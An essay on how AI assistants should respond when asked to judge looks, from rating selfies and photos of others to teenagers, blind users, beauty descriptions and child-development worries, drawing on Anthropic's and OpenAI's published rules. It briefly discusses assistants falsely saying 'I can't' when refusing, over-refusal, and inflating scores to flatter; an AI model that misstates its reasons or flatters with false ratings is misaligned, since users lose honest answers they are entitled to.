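Developers who choose a default for millions of people can at least publish the rules behind it. Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) both do this. Their rules cover part of what an assistant should say when someone asks it to judge a person, but leave much open.

### What the published rules cover

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, sets a higher standard of honesty than most people expect of one another. Under this standard, Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying it loves an unwelcome present, though it may keep an opinion to itself. It should also avoid sounding more or less certain than it is. The constitution describes giving a vague answer to avoid controversy or to placate someone as "epistemic cowardice".

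Honesty doesn't require Claude to challenge the basis of every question. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the framework of tarot. An assistant could likewise explain what modelling agencies look for without endorsing it. Askell and colleagues want more care where such an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine. The PSL scale from the incel forums seems to need similar care. An assistant can explain the scale to a worried father without placing his son in one of its tiers.

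Users may also ask Claude for very harsh feedback, such as brutal honesty about their work. It is unclear whether this permission extends to looks, because a writer can revise a bad chapter but people don't choose their faces.

Askell and colleagues worry that Claude, because it talks to so many people, could cause "a homogenization of views" by nudging them all towards its own. On ethics, they hope for judgments that people from many traditions would find sensible, though they admit this aim isn't fully neutral. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write AI constitutions, so the models may end up with those groups' outlook.

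OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users can change. If a user asks for a roast, for example, the model should generally oblige, even though its defaults discourage abuse. A request for a rating is different because the user usually intends to believe the answer, whereas a user who asks for a roast knows the insults are a game.

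On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes following relevant social norms. But norms for rating faces conflict. Rating a friend's face with a number would be rude at most dinner tables, whereas members of the looksmaxxing chat group that Dazed visited expect it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style and wants models to follow users' preferences more closely.

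OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Examples could teach that judgment, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

In 2025 OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people from many countries to compare possible replies to value-laden requests, and it found that their choices mostly agreed with the Spec. A survey like this measures which replies people prefer, so it can't establish whether those replies are accurate.

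OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, address judging people from pictures and voices. The 2023 card for GPT-4V, an early ChatGPT model that could read images, warned of "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that neither the image nor the user's text supports. When asked to advise a woman in a photograph, an early version of the model focused on her weight. The 2024 card for GPT-4o, which could also process audio, listed a speaker's attractiveness among the things the model should refuse to guess from a voice.

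By that test, guessing from a portrait whether a man is honest is ungrounded, because his face doesn't show it. Estimating how strangers would rate the portrait is better grounded, because they would see the same picture as the assistant.

None of this settles whether an assistant should give an adult a numerical rating of her own selfie. Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness, honesty and harm doesn't mention rating people's looks, and neither does OpenAI's March explanation of its Spec. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

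### Three ways to be pluralist

A pluralistic model can represent or serve several standards. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism.

An **Overton-pluralist** model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public will tolerate at a given time. A **steerable** model adopts whatever standard the user or developer asks for. A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as some population would give it. For a request *x*, an answer *y* and a population *G*, this means

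$$P(\text{model answers } y \mid x) = P(\text{a member of } G \text{ answers } y \mid x)$$

Suppose that 20% of a population would give a photo a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5. If 1,000 people uploaded that photo, a distributional model would give about 200 of them a 3, 500 a 4 and 300 a 5. The model would represent the population well, but each user would get only one randomly chosen person's rating, and might get a different one if they asked again.

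A better reply to one person would describe the spread of opinion, such as "about half would say 4, and more of the rest would rate higher than lower." Models are also suited to this kind of reply, since Nicole Meister and colleagues (2024) found that they were generally better at stating how a group's opinions divide than at reproducing that division by answering many times.

Distributional pluralism is more useful when a request leaves the model free to invent. If a million people ask for a heroine, giving each a different one contributes less to homogenization than giving them all the same one. Training models on human preferences may work against this. Sorensen and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions tended to match people's answers less well after such training.

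Steering a model toward a culture's standard works if the model has learned that standard. The comparison with 90 societies showed that models underestimate how much norms differ, so an assistant that answers "as a Nigerian would" may partly be giving its usual answer with superficial changes.

Overton pluralism, in which an assistant presents the range of reasonable answers, suits questions of value, such as whether a scarred face can be beautiful. But it is hard to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. By the second criterion, approving of breaking girls' feet would have been a reasonable answer in nineteenth-century China. An assistant therefore needs a limit on harm that doesn't depend on how many people agree with an answer.

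Models do not yet represent the range of people's views well. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) put 60 questions to eight models and asked 1,209 Americans whether the replies represented their views. On a scale where 1 means people of every viewpoint felt represented, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Longer replies might score higher, but few people who ask a simple question want to read seven positions on it.

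### Five replies to "rate my face"

An assistant can respond to a selfie in at least five ways:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't rate people's looks." |
| Say that beauty is subjective | "Everyone is beautiful in their own way." |
| Flatter | "A solid 8, with lovely eyes!" |
| Estimate | "Young Americans might average about 3.5 out of 7, but I could easily be a point out." |
| Advise | "Stand further from the camera and face the window." |

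An assistant that refuses to give a score should say "I won't" rather than "I can't", which is untrue because the same models produce scores when a researcher words the request differently. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to decline without giving reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is declining, but they reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described an earlier version of the spec that was meant to list every reason for refusing. Under that approach, vague awkwardness isn't a sufficient reason.

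A refusal can also hurt. Claude scored most of the faces that Grandas and colleagues showed it and refused only a few. A user who is refused after her friend got a 5 will probably take it as a judgment of her looks. A company that wants its assistant to refuse should make it refuse everyone, though some users will then go to an app that scores anybody.

**Saying that beauty is subjective** is defensible if the user wants to know whether she is truly beautiful, since philosophers still dispute whether that question has one right answer. It is misleading if she wants to know how people would score the photo, because people's ratings agree a good deal and she could find out by asking enough of them. This answer rarely hurts anyone, but she may reasonably take it as a polite way of saying "ugly".

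**Flattering.** If an assistant expects people to rate a face 5, presenting an 8 as its sincere rating is a lie. If every photo gets an 8, the scores also don't help the user choose between them. Generous scoring, usually excused as kindness, makes a 6 an insult once users learn that nearly everyone gets at least a 7. Current models' inflated scores may already have this effect, even if no developer intended it.

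**Estimating.** This reply answers the descriptive question directly. The trouble is how little an honest estimate can say. By the earlier rough calculation, one score from Claude or GPT correlates with the human consensus at about 0.68. Suppose that a panel's average ratings have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the seven-point scale (the 0.8 is invented), and that the model scores a face one standard deviation above its own usual score. The best estimate of the panel's rating, with a 95% range, is then

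$$3.0 + 0.68 \times 0.8 \;\pm\; 1.96 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.68^2} \approx 3.5 \pm 1.15$$

An assistant that answers "6.8" implies a precision it doesn't have. The range runs from about 2.4 to 4.7, which would include about three-quarters of all faces. It covers only the panel's average, and individual members would differ more. The 0.68 figure comes from standardized portraits, so the error for a snapshot judged by people in Lagos is unknown and probably larger.

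**Advising.** Advice is often what the user needs. Brittany Ward and colleagues (2018) calculated that a portrait taken from 12 inches away makes the base of the nose look about 30% wider than one taken from five feet. Many people who dislike their nose in selfies could therefore improve the picture by holding the phone farther away. But advice assumes that something needs changing, and a user who was only curious may take it as a list of faults. Advice about light, distance, haircuts and clothes is easy to try and to undo. An assistant that suggests jaw surgery unprompted, however politely, is doing what the Looksmaxxing GPT did.

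### Should a number be the default?

Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because an assistant's reply to one of them is in effect a policy for all of them. Some people who send a selfie are choosing a profile picture. Others may have body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in appearance that other people barely notice.

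Suppose that a number is worth 1 unit to a user who can take it lightly and does 20 units of harm to a user with the disorder, and that *p* is the share who have it. Giving the number does more good than harm if

$$1 - p > 20p, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

David Veale and colleagues (2016) combined earlier surveys and estimated that 1.9% of adults in the community have body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 13.2% of people seeking cosmetic surgery. The share among people who ask a machine to rate them is probably somewhere between, so it could be above or below the threshold. The figure of 20 is also a guess. Researchers could narrow down both numbers, but for now the calculation mainly shows what the two sides disagree about.

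People who favour giving the number can say that an adult asked a clear question about her own face and should get an answer. They can add that if the assistant refuses, a rating app will give her a score to two decimal places and show her an advertisement for fillers.

> "I'd guess that strangers would put this photo slightly above the middle of the scale, but I could easily be wrong by a point either way. I'm judging only one picture, and people who know you will see you differently."

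People who would withhold such a rough number can say that it is worth little to anyone and could hurt the users who most want it. They would ask what the number is for.

> "I could only give you a very rough guess, so a score probably wouldn't tell you much. Is this for a profile? If you send two or three photos, I'll tell you which works best and why."

The second answer seems the better default while the estimates are this poor, since a curious user has to send only one more message to get the number. If she repeats that she wants it, the assistant can respect her decision by giving the first answer. The case for giving the estimate straight away would be stronger if tests on panels from several countries showed better calibration.

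### A photo of someone else

A woman who uploads a photo of her own face has agreed to hear an opinion of it, but a colleague whose photo she uploads hasn't agreed to be judged. In 2003 Mark Zuckerberg, then a Harvard student, took students' photos from university websites and built Facemash, where visitors chose the better-looking of two people. Students objected, and he took it down within days. An assistant that scores anybody's photo would let each user privately get ratings of people who haven't agreed to be rated.

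The user often has a better question behind the request. If a man asks for a score for a colleague, a suitable reply might be:

> "I'd rather not score her, since she hasn't asked me to. If you're wondering whether to invite her out, how do the two of you get on? That matters more than how a stranger would rate her."

An assistant's answer about a photo can depend on why the user is asking. If someone is helping a friend choose a dating profile picture, or an actor is choosing a portrait for casting directors to judge, the assistant can compare how well each photo suits that purpose. If a landlord asks whether a prospective tenant "looks honest", the assistant should say that a photograph can't show this and suggest references.

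Reasonable people disagree about celebrities. One view is that a film star's looks are already a matter of public discussion, so an assistant may report their reputation:

> "Plenty of people think so: *People* magazine has named George Clooney its Sexiest Man Alive twice."

Another view is that an assistant can report a person's reputation but should not give new scores of its own, because users will soon ask it to score politicians, newsreaders and people who became famous by accident.

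> "I can tell you what critics and fans have written about his looks, but I don't give people scores of my own."

The difference is small for Clooney, but it matters more for a woman who became known last week through a viral video of her crying on a train.

### A teenager, or someone in distress

A user who mentions homework, a school dance and her mother's rules about phones is probably a child, even if the account says otherwise. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to weigh signs like these but not to guess someone's age from inconclusive ones. A youthful face alone is weak evidence, and treating every young-looking adult as a child would be insulting. OpenAI has separate principles for users under 18, and the parental controls it introduced in 2025 reduce teenagers' exposure to "extreme beauty ideals".

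For a probable teenager, the default should be no score at all. The reply ought to make clear that the photo isn't the reason.

> "I don't rate anyone who might be under 18, whatever they look like. It sounds like this is bothering you, though. Did somebody say something, or have you been worrying about it for a while?"

The question matters because the right advice depends on the answer. If a girl's classmates have posted a ranking of faces, an adult at school needs to deal with it. A girl who has been skipping meals needs to see a doctor, and praise for her looks won't replace that.

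An adult may be distressed too. Britain's guidelines on body dysmorphic disorder suggest asking people who worry about their looks how many hours a day they spend thinking about them, and treat more than an hour as a warning sign. People with the disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and the relief tends to wear off quickly. If a man uploads a photo of his nose for the ninth time in an evening, telling him again that it looks fine may keep him seeking reassurance, even if that's true.

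> "I've told you what I see, and I don't think a ninth answer will help more than the others did. If worries about your nose take up more than an hour of most days, it's worth telling a doctor, because there is therapy for this."

However, refusing all reassurance would be a mistake. An assistant can truthfully answer someone who asks once, ten minutes before a wedding, whether her face is blotchy from crying. If it is a bit red, the assistant can say so and suggest cold water.

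### A blind user asks what someone looks like

In 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, tested a service that describes pictures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V says users wanted to know about their own faces and those of people they met and people on social media. It notes that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. When the app began to hide faces for privacy reasons, Jonathan Mosen, a blind user, complained publicly that he was being denied information sighted people could see.

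His complaint is strong. The person in the picture loses very little privacy if a blind friend learns that she has curly hair, while a refusal harms only the blind user. An assistant should therefore describe what is visible, in roughly the order a sighted person would notice it.

> "She looks about forty, with dark brown skin, short grey curls and large red glasses. She's laughing with her head tilted back, and she has a long scar on her left cheek."

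The description should mention the scar because anyone who looked would see it. Leaving it out would be a small version of what image generators do when told to avoid disfigured faces. Calling it "unfortunate" would add a judgment the user didn't ask for.

The harder case is a blind man who asks whether his date is good-looking. One answer rests on equal access. A sighted man forms an impression at once, so a blind man should have the nearest thing to it:

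> "I think many people would find her attractive, mostly because of her smile, but tastes differ and I'm judging from one photo."

The other answer gives more weight to the woman's interests and to the model's defects. Her date could meet her already influenced by the model's bias, and he can't check for that bias by looking at her.

> "I'd rather describe her than judge her, so you can ask me about things like her expression, her clothes or how she holds herself."

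A blind man who relies on the app for a first impression would take on the model's prejudices, whereas a sighted man's prejudices are his own. On balance the first answer still seems fairer, provided that the description comes before the verdict, so that he can consider for himself whether grey curls and a loud laugh appeal to him.

### "Describe a beautiful woman"

If the user names no culture, the assistant has to invent a woman, and she will probably be young, slim and light-skinned by default. Asking for more details every time would be tedious. Listing what twelve cultures admire would be worse, since most people who send this request want a single description.

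For a request like this, it makes sense for answers to vary across users. The assistant can choose one particular woman, choose differently the next time, and say in a sentence that it has made a choice.

> "She's in her fifties and broad-shouldered, with a gap between her front teeth that shows when she laughs, and the whole market looks up when she arrives. That's one of many possibilities. If you tell me where your story is set, I can describe someone who belongs there."

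Some writers would object that they asked for beauty and got a lesson in open-mindedness. A romance may need a heroine whom most of its readers will find beautiful without an argument, and such a writer could prefer this:

> "She had a calm, even face, very dark eyes and thick black hair that she never quite managed to pin up."

This answer relies on features with wide appeal and lets the reader imagine her skin colour, age and build. It is less vivid but imposes less on the reader. Neither version is wrong, and an assistant that has seen the previous chapter should know which one fits.

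An assistant should offer variety only where the request leaves room for it. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after it had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. A user who asks for a beautiful woman at the court of Heian Japan has already specified a time and place, so the right answer probably includes blackened teeth.

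### "What is considered attractive in Nigeria?"

This question is about a particular population, so answering "beauty is subjective" would evade it. An assistant could also easily answer with a stereotype. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and several hundred languages, and tastes there have changed within living memory. Among the Efik people around Calabar, families traditionally secluded girls before marriage and fed them well, because people admired a full figure. In 2001 Agbani Darego, a slim Nigerian, won Miss World. Reporters soon described young women in Lagos who wanted to look like her and older Nigerians who thought her too thin.

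The often-repeated claim that 77% of Nigerian women use skin-lightening products seems to come from a survey, published in 2002, of a few hundred traders in Lagos, some of them men. An assistant that cites the figure should say who was surveyed rather than present it as a fact about Nigerian women.

> "Many older Nigerians admire a fuller figure, while fashion and beauty contests in Lagos have favoured slimmer women since about 2001. Tastes also differ by region and religion, and I know less about Nigerian tastes than about American ones. Did you mean women or men, and is it for something in particular?"

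The question at the end is useful because a costume designer, a nervous fiancé and a sociology student would each need a different second paragraph. The admission of ignorance is also useful, because it prompts the user to check the answer with people who live there.

### "Is it normal that I have no wish for friends?"

An assistant can take the three meanings of "normal" in turn, with a few words on each.

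Not wanting friends is uncommon, though nobody seems to have measured how uncommon. In a 2021 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, 12% of Americans said they had no close friends, but many of them may have wanted some. A lack of desire for close relationships is one of seven signs of schizoid personality disorder in the American psychiatric manual, but a diagnosis requires at least four, so this sign alone is not enough. Losing interest in people one used to enjoy is more worrying than a lifelong preference for having no friends, because it can be a symptom of depression.

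Acceptance of solitary people varies with place. Xinyin Chen and colleagues (2011) found that children in rural China who preferred to be alone tended to have more trouble with classmates and at school, whereas North American studies had mostly found that such children were doing fairly well. A solitary man may have problems in a village where everyone helps with the harvest that he wouldn't have in a city flat.

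> "Most people want some friends, so you're in a minority, but that doesn't mean anything is wrong with you. If you used to enjoy company and that has faded, especially along with your sleep, appetite or other interests, I'd suggest talking to a doctor. Has it always been like this?"

There is a disagreement about what to add if he replies that he has always been this way and is content. Aristotle thought that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good thing. Someone who agrees with him would want the assistant to say a word for friendship:

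> "Then there's nothing to fix. I'd still stay in touch with one or two people, since illness and old age are harder alone, and some people discover late that they like a little company."

Someone closer to Mill's view would stop after the first sentence, because the man knows his own life and didn't ask for improvement. Both answers are honest, but the longer one offers a reason he may not have considered, while the shorter one respects the reason he gave. The choice might depend on whether he sounds settled or is still asking.

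Neither answer should present the assistant as a substitute for friends. Companies that sell AI companions gain from customers who have nobody else. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care whether someone who relies on it for support also has other sources.

### A parent worried about a child

Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old daughter doesn't look at people, doesn't turn round when somebody calls her name, and has stopped saying several words she used to say. She adds that children in her family don't look adults in the eye, and that her own mother says not to worry.

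An assistant trained to respect other cultures may wrongly agree with the grandmother. Customs about eye contact differ, but no custom makes a two-year-old lose words. Doctors recommend prompt assessment for any child who loses language. Not responding to a name can also be a sign of deafness, which a hearing test will detect.

> "I'd take her to a doctor this week and tell them she has stopped using words she used to say, because that needs checking in any child. I'd also ask for a hearing test. Your family's custom may explain some of the looking away, but it wouldn't explain the lost words."

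Too much tact can do harm. Young Shin Kim and colleagues (2011) screened schoolchildren in part of Goyang, a city in South Korea, and estimated that 2.64% were autistic. About two-thirds of the autistic children were in ordinary schools, and most of that group had no diagnosis and no support. The anthropologist Roy Richard Grinker, who worked on the study, has described Korean families who preferred a diagnosis of attachment disorder. That diagnosis implied that the mother's care was at fault, but the condition seemed curable and was less likely to harm the marriage prospects of the child's siblings. An assistant that deferred to these families about what could be discussed would have helped to keep their children's autism hidden.

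The opposite mistake is to treat every difference as a symptom. The CDC's milestone lists for small children, revised in 2022, give ages by which at least 75% of children can do something. Up to a quarter of children therefore miss any one milestone at the listed age, and most of them are fine. An assistant should advise parents to raise a single late milestone at the next check-up, and to make an appointment now if their child has lost skills.

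Suppose a father writes that his seven-year-old son lowers his eyes whenever his grandfather speaks to him, and that a teacher from another country has called this a problem. The boy chats happily with his cousins and looks at them when they play.

> "That sounds like the manners your family has taught him, especially since he looks at his cousins without trouble. You could explain the custom to his teacher and ask whether anything else worries her, such as how he gets on with other children."

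Both parents mentioned eye contact and a family custom, but they need nearly opposite answers. The right answer depends on whether the behaviour appears with everyone, whether it is new, and whether the child has lost any skills. If a parent writes only "my child avoids eye contact, is that normal?", the assistant should ask about those three things and the child's age before it says anything about culture.
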